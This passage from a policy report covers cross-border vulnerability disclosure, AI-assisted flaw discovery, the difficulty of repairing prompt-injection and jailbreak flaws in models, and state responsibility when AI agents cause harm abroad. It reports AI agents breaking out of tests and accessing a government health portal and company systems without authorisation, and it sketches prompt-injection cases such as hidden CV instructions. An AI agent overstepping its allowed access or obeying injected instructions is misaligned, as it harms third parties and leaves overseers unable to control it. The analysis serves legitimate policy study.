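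If a treaty required every state to report the flaws it knew about to the vendor by a fixed deadline, both governments would have to change their practice.

| Subject | United States now | China now | Under the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws that the state's own agencies find | The review board may keep them | No published procedure | The state reports them to the vendor |
| Flaws that vendors learn about | No general duty to tell the federal government | The vendor tells the industry ministry within two days | Any report to a government stays away from its intelligence services |
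| Sharing unpublished details abroad | Generally allowed, with some export controls | Only with the product's maker | Finders may also tell coordinators and other affected vendors |
| Exceptions | Partner agreements and sensitive operations | Not public | A short list that all parties can read |

The United States would lose the option of keeping a flaw secret, which is the main reason it has a review board, and would have to stop buying methods whose technical details it could not share. China would lose the same option, and it would also have to rewrite its rules on foreign sharing and keep its security services out of the ministry's database. Other governments could read the new rules but would have difficulty checking who had opened the database.

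Existing commitments don't require states to give up vulnerabilities they can exploit. The UN norm on vulnerability reporting encourages disclosure but doesn't settle what a state should do with vulnerabilities it finds itself. The European Union's 24-hour reports go to public authorities, but only after someone has exploited the flaw. The US government is setting up a vulnerability clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts think its promises are overblown but that it could help organisations decide what to patch first. If companies send Gold Eagle unrepaired flaws, China could reasonably ask whether the NSA sees them.

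A weaker treaty might let governments keep vulnerabilities secret for a limited time and require them to publish yearly totals. The US government already produces some of those totals, so these terms would be easier to accept than full disclosure.

### What AI did to the supply of flaws in 2026

These policies date from a time when finding a serious flaw usually took an expert weeks or months. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model to find flaws in important software. The launch partners that Anthropic (2026) named are all based in the United States: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. About 50 partners had access at first, and in June Anthropic extended it to roughly 150 more organisations in over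 15 countries (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within about a month the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they considered high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, but the Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* (2026) reports that only three of them warranted an entry in the CVE catalogue.

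Outsiders can follow the work on open-source software more closely. By 22 May Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those. They confirmed 1,587 as real but only 1,094 as high or critical. Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 severe flaws, and the maintainers had patched 75.

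By 2 November the total had risen to 37,966 possible flaws. Reviewers had checked 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). Anthropic marked 217 as fixed in its public ledger, which lists only some of the findings.

Critics and defenders disagree about what the low number of fixes means. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings, a rate of about 0.6%. But nobody has checked most of those findings. The fixes are about 4% of the 5,276 ledger entries that remain after removing duplicates and withdrawn reports. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger also leaves out fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products.

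Even 4% is low after seven months. Security expert Bruce Schneier had already complained in June that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details needed to judge its claims (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic blames a shortage of people to check reports and write patches, and some maintainers have asked it to slow down. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, analysed 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

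Large companies repair their own code much faster. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reported that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 vulnerabilities in its October release and credited AI for the volume. By mid-November, Microsoft had shipped over 5,100 fixes that year, compared with an average of about 100 a month in 2025.

A new problem for a treaty is that one American company, Anthropic, now has a list of thousands of confirmed or possible unrepaired flaws in software used around the world. The list falls outside the US review process, which covers government agencies but not Anthropic. A foreign government might ask for a promise that no intelligence agency can read the list. A strict duty to report every flaw at once would overwhelm the software's maintainers.

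The number of flaws found with AI would also strain the US review board. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argues that the review process needs to change to handle the coming increase. If agencies used AI to find 1,200 flaws a year and disagreed about half of them, the board would have to settle 50 cases at each monthly meeting.

### What happens to 100 withheld flaws

A secret flaw keeps its value only until somebody else finds it. Suppose a government withholds 100 flaws and outsiders independently discover a fixed share, r, of the remaining ones each year. The number still secret after t years is

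100 × (1 − r)ᵗ

| Yearly rate of discovery | Secret after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | Time until half are known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 94 | 88 | 73 | About 11 years |
| 20% | 80 | 64 | 33 | About 3 years |
| 60% | 40 | 16 | 1 | About 9 months |

The lowest rate is close to an estimate in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They studied more than 200 zero-day exploits, programs that take advantage of unknown flaws, and estimated that outsiders would find and disclose about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stockpile within a year.

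The 20% rate comes from *Taking Stock* (2017), in which Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities, mainly in browsers, Android and a common encryption library. They estimated that 15% to 20% of these vulnerabilities were discovered independently by at least two people within a year.

The two studies measured different things. Ablon and Bogart could count a rediscovery only if someone made it public, so they missed flaws that a rival spy agency had found and kept secret. Herr and colleagues used flaws that researchers had reported, which may be easier to find than those an intelligence agency chooses to keep. Both studies predate the AI models that now search for flaws. The 60% rate is hypothetical, and no published study supports it.

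The rate at which different people independently find the same flaws appears to be rising. Hackaday reports that the developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, have seen "a number of cases" in which different researchers independently found a flaw that AI had already identified. They now release fixes more often instead of saving them up. Two governments that run similar models on the same code would probably find many of the same flaws, so a stockpile built with AI may lose its secrecy faster than one built by a few gifted specialists.

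A fixed rate is a simplification, because outsiders tend to find the easy flaws early and the rest last longer. Finding a flaw also doesn't guarantee that it will be fixed. The VMware espionage group used its zero-day even though Broadcom had been among the first companies with access to Mythos Preview.

### Giving up a stockpile or using it early

When others discover vulnerabilities faster, a government gains less from keeping its own secret, which should make a duty to disclose them easier to accept. A government that expects others to find 84 of its 100 secret vulnerabilities within two years gives up much less by disclosing them than one that expects others to find 12. But the first government may also decide to exploit its vulnerabilities while it still can.

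Suppose a flaw is worth 1 unit if an agency uses it today and 3 units if the agency saves it for a crisis in two years. The expected value of waiting is 3 × (1 − r)², where r is the yearly rate of discovery and (1 − r)² is the chance that the flaw is still secret after two years. At a 6% rate this is about 2.7, and at 20% it is about 1.9, so the agency waits. At 60% it is only about 0.5, so the agency uses the flaw today. The two options are equal at a rate of about 42%.

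The government could also disclose the flaw. If it values protecting its own hospitals and companies from the flaw at 1.5 units, it will still wait at 20% but will report the flaw at 60%. If it values that protection at 0.5 units, it will attack at 60%. In this example, faster discovery makes waiting unattractive, and whether the government then reports or attacks depends on how much it values that protection.

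The figures for 2026 are consistent with either effect. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), which describes a Google study, reports that monthly disclosures doubled between January and August and that attackers exploited an average of 11 zero-days a month, up from 8 in 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) adds that the number jumped to 22 in August. That could mean attackers are using their secret vulnerabilities sooner, but one month is weak evidence, and the totals include exploitation by criminals as well as governments.

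VulnCheck's data suggest the opposite. Among flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, the share with evidence of exploitation by the day the flaw was published fell from 28.9% in 2025 to 23.4% in the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026). But the number of zero-days could still be rising if the number of flaws first exploited after publication is rising faster.

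Three kinds of evidence would be more informative:

- **The age of flaws when states first use them.** Investigators can sometimes estimate from an attacker's tools when work on them began. If the delay before first use shrinks among state groups in particular, early use is probably becoming more common.
- **The number of old flaws that governments release.** If the United States disclosed 50 previously withheld flaws in a year instead of the ten it disclosed in 2023, that would suggest stockpiles were losing their value.
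- **The rate at which unrelated finders report the same flaw.** Anthropic's ledger had 2 duplicates in September, according to Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, and 1,654 in November. Some may be flaws that other people had already reported, while others may be repeats from Anthropic's own scans. Only the former would count as independent discovery.

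States' willingness to give up vulnerabilities affects what deadline negotiators should set for doing so. If a treaty let governments keep a flaw for twelve months, an agency would have a reason to use it shortly before the deadline. A one-week deadline would leave little time to use the flaw, but governments with large stockpiles would be much less likely to sign.

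## Whether flaws in AI models can be reported and repaired across borders

A duty to disclose flaws only helps if someone can receive the report and repair the flaw. This is usually possible with ordinary software. The engineer who reported the Log4j flaw could point to the faulty code, and the maintainers released a repaired version 16 days later. Someone who discovers that a chatbot obeys hidden instructions can show its developer what she typed and what the model answered, but there is no faulty code to point to.

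### Why flaws in trained behaviour resist repair

Programmers write the software around a model, but the model's behaviour comes from training, which gradually adjusts billions of numbers to improve its answers. Each answer depends on a great many of those numbers, so a developer cannot correct a bad answer by changing a single line of code. The usual remedy is to train the model further on examples of the attack that produced the bad answer, which makes the attack work less often.

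In a hypothetical case, retraining cuts an attack's success rate from 40% to 2%. A job applicant who hides an instruction in one CV gets a single attempt, so the recruiter is now fairly safe. But someone who can send 100 emails to an automated assistant still has about an 87% chance that at least one will work (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), if the attempts are independent. The repair is also hard to confirm. If 150 test attempts all fail, the testers can be about 95% confident that the true success rate is below 2%, but only for the kinds of attack they tried.

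Retraining can also be expensive and make the model perform worse. *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022), a Georgetown University brief, describes a competition to protect image recognition systems from subtly altered pictures. The winning system's accuracy fell from 79% to 62%, it needed extra training on more than a billion images, and the alterations still fooled it more than half the time. When OpenAI noticed a bug affecting its GPT-3 model, it decided the problem did not justify retraining, which would have cost an estimated $4.6 million.

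One weakness can affect several companies. Some weaknesses, such as prompt injection, follow from the design that language models share, and others come from a published model that several companies have built products on. In either case, a report to one company doesn't protect the customers of the others.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for every customer at once, but a developer who has published the weights can only release a better version and hope that people switch. Those who have adapted the old version would have to repeat their work on the new one. Lohn and Hoffman also point out that customised models are hard to check. A security team can normally tell from a program's version number whether it has a known flaw. But further training may have weakened or worsened the flaw in a customised model, so each owner has to test their own copy.

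### What researchers proposed from 2021 to 2024

In a November 2021 Stanford working paper, *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, Dempsey and Grotto warned that too many organisations were adopting AI without knowing about its vulnerabilities. They wanted existing disclosure practices to extend to AI, US cybersecurity programmes to cover AI explicitly, and new AI policies to include cybersecurity.

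Lohn and Hoffman thought disclosure practices had to change. They recommended that disclosures focus on ways to limit the harm, because a patch might never come, and that researchers inform users as well as vendors. They noted that the British government did not disclose flaws in software it considered "vulnerable-by-design". If it treated AI the same way, many users would never learn of the risks they were taking.

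They also encouraged researchers to publish working demonstrations of attacks, partly because attacks on AI seldom worked well outside the laboratory. That reasoning is weaker now. Anyone can hide instructions in a CV, so a published demonstration of prompt injection may be usable the same day. Their advice to inform users has become more relevant, because users decide which files and tools an AI assistant can access.

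*Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposed a process for reporting "flaws", defined as any unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of a model's design. Adjudicating which reports were valid would help a researcher whose report a company had dismissed. However, the definition also covers plain mistakes, so it is too broad for a security treaty. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that neither ordinary cybersecurity reporting nor general AI incident reporting meets the needs of AI security.

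### Which reports companies accept

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. Of these companies, 36% had no public channel for reporting a vulnerability, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Among companies that provide the models themselves, 8% lacked a channel and 48% mentioned AI.

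The policies that mention AI flaws differ widely on which flaws researchers may report. The table shows how often they accept or exclude some common types. Jailbreaking means getting a model to ignore its safety rules, and a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.

| Type of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
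| Copying a model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Companies often exclude flaws because they are hard to repair or confirm. Google says in its policy that fully preventing jailbreaks may be impossible and that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. OpenAI excludes some issues because it cannot fix them directly, and Meta excludes some that researchers cannot reproduce consistently. These are sensible reasons not to pay a reward, but weaker reasons to refuse the report, because a company that cannot repair a flaw may still be able to limit the harm.

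A reporting channel also doesn't guarantee a response. Piao and colleagues recount how Boucher and colleagues told several companies that a single imperceptible change to a text could disrupt their language systems. Boucher's group received little response, and most of the companies did not fix the flaw at the time.

Independent testers have begun to write their own disclosure policies. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard requires evaluators to have one, and the *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, is meant to comply with it. Transluce gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities, which it defines as flaws that could soon cause concrete harm and that have a feasible technical fix. These include jailbreaks that work very broadly. Transluce puts other problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category. If a treaty used this definition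 of a vulnerability, its duty to disclose would leave out some of the flaws that are hardest to repair.

Shared databases of AI incidents also exist, but they record what has already gone wrong. The AI Incident Database, which relies on submissions from journalists, researchers and users, had 1,130 incidents by the end of 2024. Piao and colleagues found that most public incidents involving the companies they studied concerned harmful content, not technical attacks. Regulators can learn from these records, but a company in another country would not find out from them about a flaw in its model that nobody has exploited yet.

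### Legal protection for researchers

A researcher who tests someone else's AI system may break an anti-hacking law or the company's terms of use. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that leading companies' terms prohibited much outside safety research, so researchers risked losing their accounts or being sued. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a "safe harbour", a promise not to take action against people who test in good faith.

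According to Piao and colleagues' figures, about a fifth of the 264 companies offered some form of safe harbour. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for finding flaws, announced a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to sue researchers for authorised testing and to support them if somebody else does, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. The safe harbour is voluntary and cannot prevent a criminal prosecution. The US Justice Department has had a policy against prosecuting good-faith security research since 2022, but HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop that the policy does not necessarily cover all AI research.

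Portugal has gone further by changing its law. Decree-Law 125/2025, published in December 2025, protects people who help identify vulnerabilities in good faith, according to HackerOne's *A Safer Future for Security Research*. Among other conditions, researchers must delete any data they obtained no later than ten days after the repair, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers* explains. That deadline works for a flaw that can be patched, but it is unclear when it would start for one that a company can reduce but not eliminate.

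The British government's plan is much narrower. According to The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, people briefed on the plan in 2026 said that it would protect only the scanning of internet-facing systems and that researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability. Only British nationals with a particular accreditation would qualify, about 300 people at the time. This would be little help in testing AI models, because testers can only find out whether a model obeys a hidden instruction by giving it one.

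None of these protections extends automatically to another country. Portugal can promise not to prosecute a researcher in Lisbon, but it cannot make that promise for the country where the company or its servers are. A treaty could protect researchers across borders, which companies and single governments cannot do.

### The CVE list and the European database

Defenders in different countries need to know that they are discussing the same flaw. They can do this with the identifiers in the CVE list, such as the one Apache assigned to the Log4j flaw. Each identifier comes with a short public record of the products affected. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, runs the programme, and CISA pays for it. More than 500 organisations can assign identifiers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). An authority of last resort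 assigns them for products that none of the others cover.

A flaw can receive a CVE identifier even if nobody has reported it to the supplier. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* allow a busy authority of last resort to skip notifying suppliers that are not numbering authorities. The programme also doesn't check whether anyone has repaired the flaw.

In April 2025 MITRE warned that its US government contract to run the CVE vulnerability database was about to expire. KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) reported that MITRE expected the website to stay up but no new entries to appear after 16 April, and that it predicted damage to national databases, security tools and incident response. CISA then extended the $57.8 million contract for 11 months, according to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE*.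 CISA later said that the problem had been contract administration, not funding, and that the service had never been interrupted.

Either explanation is a problem for other countries, because the lapse of one American contract could have stopped a service they all use. The programme was adding about 132 records a day in 2025, so a month's halt would have left roughly 4,000 flaws without a common name. In January 2026 the programme's board heard that there would be no funding gap when the extension ended. But a treaty that required states to use CVE identifiers would still depend on US government funding.

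The European Union Vulnerability Database, which ENISA opened in May 2025, reduces this dependence only partly. It gives Europe a public source under its own control, but many of its entries still come from the CVE list. A 2022 EU cybersecurity directive had already called for the database, so it was not a response to the scare. It combines the CVE records with information from vendors and national response teams, and gives each entry a European number. Under Article 17 of the Cyber Resilience Act, ENISA also adds flaws that manufacturers have reported to the authorities, once a fix or mitigation exists and the manufacturer agrees.

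AI flaws receive CVE identifiers when they occur in a particular product. For example, GCVE's *CWE-1427*, a page from a parallel numbering system, lists a prompt injection flaw in GitLab, a platform for software developers. An attacker could use the flaw to extract the contents of a private issue. The record names the affected versions, so customers know which update to install.

Experts disagree about whether a model itself should receive a CVE identifier. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that most attacks on models exploit properties that all models share, so users would learn nothing useful from an identifier for one model. NVIDIA thinks the repair belongs in the application, which controls who can query the model and what happens to its answers. It accepts one possible exception, a model with a deliberately planted backdoor, because people can identify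 and avoid the specific weights that were tampered with.

NVIDIA has an interest in this question because it publishes models, but the CVE Program's own experts tend to agree with the company. A January 2025 survey by the programme's AI working group produced "surprisingly mixed results" about which AI flaws deserved identifiers (CVE Program, 2025). By October the group had drafted guidance and told the CVE Board that most problems arise in applications, not models (CVE Board, 2025).

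The newest projects mostly deal with flaws that AI finds in ordinary software. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out how leading AI companies could assign CVE numbers to flaws they discover in other people's products. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that Gold Eagle, the US clearinghouse, also handles software vulnerabilities that AI discovers. Neither project is designed to coordinate repairs to trained models.

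### One flaw in two companies' products and an open-weight model

Suppose a company in Toronto publishes the weights of a language model and also sells an office assistant that runs on it. A company in Seoul has adapted the weights for its own assistant. A researcher in Lisbon finds that a sequence of invisible characters in a document makes the model treat the text that follows as instructions from its operator.

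She can begin safely by downloading the weights and testing them on her own computer, because this does not involve entering anyone else's system. To find out whether the two assistants are affected, she has to send each one a document. Portuguese law may protect her at home, but she also has to consider Canadian and South Korean law and both companies' terms.

She can report the flaw to the Toronto company through the ordinary procedure if the company has a reporting channel and accepts reports of prompt injection. The procedure fails when she tries to identify everyone else who needs to know, because the Seoul company may not say publicly which model it uses, and the Toronto company may have no record of who downloaded the weights. The Toronto company's terms may also discourage her from telling anyone else. In its policy, for example, Anthropic asks researchers not to reveal a flaw to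 third parties without notice from the company, although Anthropic says it only wants to coordinate the timing.

A coordinator such as CERT/CC could contact Seoul and other companies likely to use the model, but this works less well if nobody is clearly responsible for a copy. At a CVE Program (2026) forum, a CISA official described the same difficulty with abandoned software, where it may be unclear who should assign an identifier.

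Each company can obtain an identifier for its own assistant, as GitLab did. But two separate records might not show that the flaw came from the same weights, and people who run other copies would have no reason to read either one. NVIDIA's argument is less persuasive here because the flaw is specific to one family of models. A shared identifier would help those people recognise that their copies have the flaw too.

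The companies also need different amounts of time to fix the flaw. Suppose the Toronto company starts removing invisible characters from incoming documents within a week, the Seoul company needs three weeks to do the same, and a retrained model will take three months. They could try to keep the details secret for three weeks, until both have the filter, but the secret might not hold. In 2026 a researcher agreed on a five-day embargo with Linux distributors, and others who had found the same class of flaw broke it within hours, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*.

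No embargo can include everyone who owns an open copy, because nobody has a list of them. The only way to reach them all is to publish the flaw, which also tells attackers how to use it. Publishing is probably worthwhile in this example, since anyone can filter out invisible characters. If there were no simple protection, publishing the details might help attackers more than defenders. Three more months of retraining in Toronto would still not change the weights other people had already downloaded.

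### Duties that could be written now

A treaty could already require each state to make AI companies have a contact point for reports about trained behaviour as well as ordinary bugs. Most companies in the study by Piao and colleagues have a reporting channel, so the duty would mainly affect those without one and those that exclude difficult flaws. A national coordinator could take reports when a company is too small to handle them or does not answer, provided the state kept the reports from its intelligence services.

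A time limit for replying is also practical, since 65% of the policies that mention AI flaws already include a commitment on response times. A company could be required to acknowledge a report within, say, five working days and to state within 30 days whether it accepts the flaw, what it will do and whom it will warn. It would not have to repair the flaw by then.

States could also agree not to prosecute good-faith researchers who meet set conditions, and to recognise each other's protections. The conditions would have to let researchers confirm a flaw, which the British plan apparently would not do. This duty needs no advance in AI research, but it requires governments to change their criminal law, which they may find harder than setting up an email address to receive reports.

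A treaty written now could not sensibly set a fixed deadline for removing every reported flaw, because a company might do everything possible and still miss it. The treaty could instead require the company to reduce the danger and report what remains, much as the Cyber Resilience Act accepts a mitigating measure. It also could not require a developer to recall published weights or warn everyone who holds a copy. At most, developers could publish a warning and a corrected version, and companies that sell products could keep a record of the models they build on.

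## Who answers when an AI system does damage in another country

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened non-public files on an Australian government website. OpenAI is an American company, so Australia might have asked the United States to take responsibility. The request would probably have failed, because a state is not responsible under international law for everything that companies on its territory do.

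### When a company's act counts as a state's act

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, included articles setting out the general rules on state responsibility in its *Report on the work of its fifty-third session* (2001). The General Assembly took note of the articles that December. States have never turned them into a treaty, but courts treat much of the text as existing law.

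Article 2 of the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) sets two conditions for state responsibility. An action or failure to act must be attributable to the state, and it must breach one of the state's international obligations.

Attribution in this legal sense differs from forensic attribution, which means finding out who carried out an intrusion. Investigators might prove that an intruder was a particular company's agent, but that proof would not by itself make the company's home state responsible for the intrusion.

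*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) identifies two routes to legal attribution as the most important here. Under Article 4, the conduct of a state organ, such as a military cyber command, is the state's own conduct. Under Article 8, so is the conduct of private people acting on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice set a strict test for control in 1986, in a case about American support for rebels in Nicaragua. It held that the state needed effective control over the particular operations, and that financing, organising and equipping the rebels, and even selecting their targets, was not enough.

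A laboratory's agent in an ordinary commercial test meets neither condition. Nobody in government ran it or told it what to do, and a public contract or subsidy would not change that. The agent's autonomy makes no difference, because Articles 4 and 8 apply the same way whether a person or a machine performs the act. But if a government's own AI testing institute lost control of an agent, the state would be responsible for what the agent did, even if no official had intended it.

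### Responsibility for failing to act

A state can still be responsible for its own inaction. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. The International Court of Justice could not establish who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had failed to warn the ships. According to CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, a legal guide from a NATO-linked cyber defence centre in Tallinn, the Court relied on a duty not to knowingly let one's territory be used for "acts contrary to the rights of other States".

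Lawyers call this duty due diligence. Coco and de Souza Dias, in *‘Cyber Due Diligence’*, describe it as a promising way to hold states accountable for harmful cyber operations without attribution. In a case like the Medicare one, Australia would have to show that the American authorities knew of the intrusion, could have acted and did not take reasonable steps. It would not have to show that Washington had ordered or controlled the intrusion. A government that promptly tried to stop an intrusion and failed would not be in breach.

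In cases involving AI agents, the government's knowledge is the hardest of these to prove. A test may last only a few hours on a company's own machines, and the government learns of an escape only if somebody reports it. No US federal law requires AI companies to report escapes, so the US government is less informed but also less exposed to a claim. A government that requires reports takes on more responsibility, because it can no longer say it didn't know. Every government has known since the disclosures of July 2026 that agents sometimes escape from tests, but this falls far short of knowing about a particular intrusion.

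### Binding law or voluntary norm

States disagree about whether due diligence is a legal duty in cyberspace. In 2015 the UN's expert group listed it as norm (c) of eleven voluntary norms, and UNIDIR's *Due Diligence in Cyberspace* (2023) also describes it as voluntary. Many governments have since published their own legal positions.

| Position on due diligence in cyberspace | States |
|---|---|
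| A binding obligation | Costa Rica, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Sweden, Switzerland |
| A voluntary norm | Canada, Israel, New Zealand, the United Kingdom |

Supporters of a binding duty argue that the Corfu Channel rule concerns the use of territory in general, so there is no reason to exempt computers. CCDCOE takes this view but acknowledges that it is controversial. Israel said in 2020 that due diligence seems useful in fields such as environmental law but has not become a binding rule for cyber operations. Britain argues that states' description of due diligence as a non-binding norm indicates that there is not yet enough state practice to establish a customary rule (CCDCOE reproduces the statement). The United States told the UN in 2021 that it had not found the state practice needed to support a general obligation.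 The US position matters a great deal because the country is the home state of most of the companies involved.

The British argument is good evidence of what governments meant in 2015. It is weaker evidence against the older duty, because states can repeat an existing obligation in a voluntary text without abolishing it.

CircleID's *Five Things the UN Permanent Mechanism on Cybersecurity Must Actually Deliver* claims that the UN expert group of 2021 explicitly confirmed a government's obligation to do what it reasonably can to stop harmful activity under way on its soil. The group called this only an "expectation". The article is more convincing on enforcement. Fraud compounds in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos have taken an estimated $75 billion from victims since 2020, and although their locations are known, no state has enforced the duty against the governments concerned. Agreement that the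 duty is binding would not by itself make states act on it.

The norm also fits AI accidents poorly. It covers "internationally wrongful acts", which strictly speaking only states can commit, so a private company's accident falls outside it unless governments read the phrase broadly. And the expectation to end ongoing activity does little about an intrusion that ended before anyone noticed it.

### The Medicare portal

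The portal publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The breach may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Most of the dates come from documents that the government released on 23 November, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* summarises.

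| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens non-public files | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
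| 24 September | The government makes it public | 97 |

Some reports date the access to 18 June, which it still was in the United States.

OpenAI said that the agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The government was angry instead about how long OpenAI took to report the incident. OpenAI said it had spent that time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It then wrote to a mailbox meant for tips from the public, where staff found the message almost 36 hours later. Australian officials took another eight days to tell the prime minister's office.

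A parliamentary committee on AI, set up in August, questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologised and said OpenAI had learnt that it is better to inform people "even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported, so tracing the breach to OpenAI depended on the company disclosing it.

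On 12 October the committee advised Prime Minister Anthony Albanese to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Its final report has 46 recommendations, including clear deadlines for reporting incidents. After a separate review, the government promised on 10 November to create an AI safety regulator and to penalise companies that do not quickly notify it of cybersecurity incidents. It plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

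Nobody has faced any consequence under existing law. The federal police told parliament they had received no formal report of a crime and had not begun an investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reported that the agent had broken no current law, but no court has ruled on this, and Albanese did not answer directly when journalists asked.

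A claim against the United States would have been weaker still. OpenAI's conduct was not attributable to the American government, and nothing public suggests that its officials knew of the intrusion in June. Even if every state accepted due diligence as binding law, Australia would have struggled to show a breach.

### The intrusions into companies

The Hugging Face attack, by contrast, came to light because the victim noticed it. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face made it public on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its own agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face could start defending itself before it knew whose agents were attacking it. Both companies are American, so any remedy lies in American law, and no foreign government has a claim.

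Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had committed three break-ins during tests. The models had internet access by mistake, according to Sibenco. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April, so up to about three months passed before the public knew. Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a test in May, according to bzh.life's Ukrainian news report *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, which does not mention when Google told the companies.

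Developers found more victims when they searched their old records. By October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide. The search covered about 50 petabytes of data and cost more than $500,000 a day. A duty to report known incidents would therefore miss many others unless companies also had to search for them.

No rule made for AI agents required any of these companies to tell foreign victims. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that notification was at their discretion, and said they would welcome a legal duty. Little is public about compensation in any of the cases.

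Future cases may be harder to trace than OpenAI's, since the company had central records and a reason to protect its reputation. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where about 17,000 people controlled more than 1.5 million agent accounts, an average of nearly ninety each. If one of those agents broke into a hospital abroad, investigators would have to find its owner before any court or government could act.

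### Three ways to make somebody answer

A victim can already sue or ask for a prosecution in their own country's courts. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access navigating privacy and cybersecurity risks*, a guide by the law firm Sparke Helmore, explains that Australians could use information from a data breach notice to consider a claim for serious invasion of privacy, and could ask a court to make the company disclose more.

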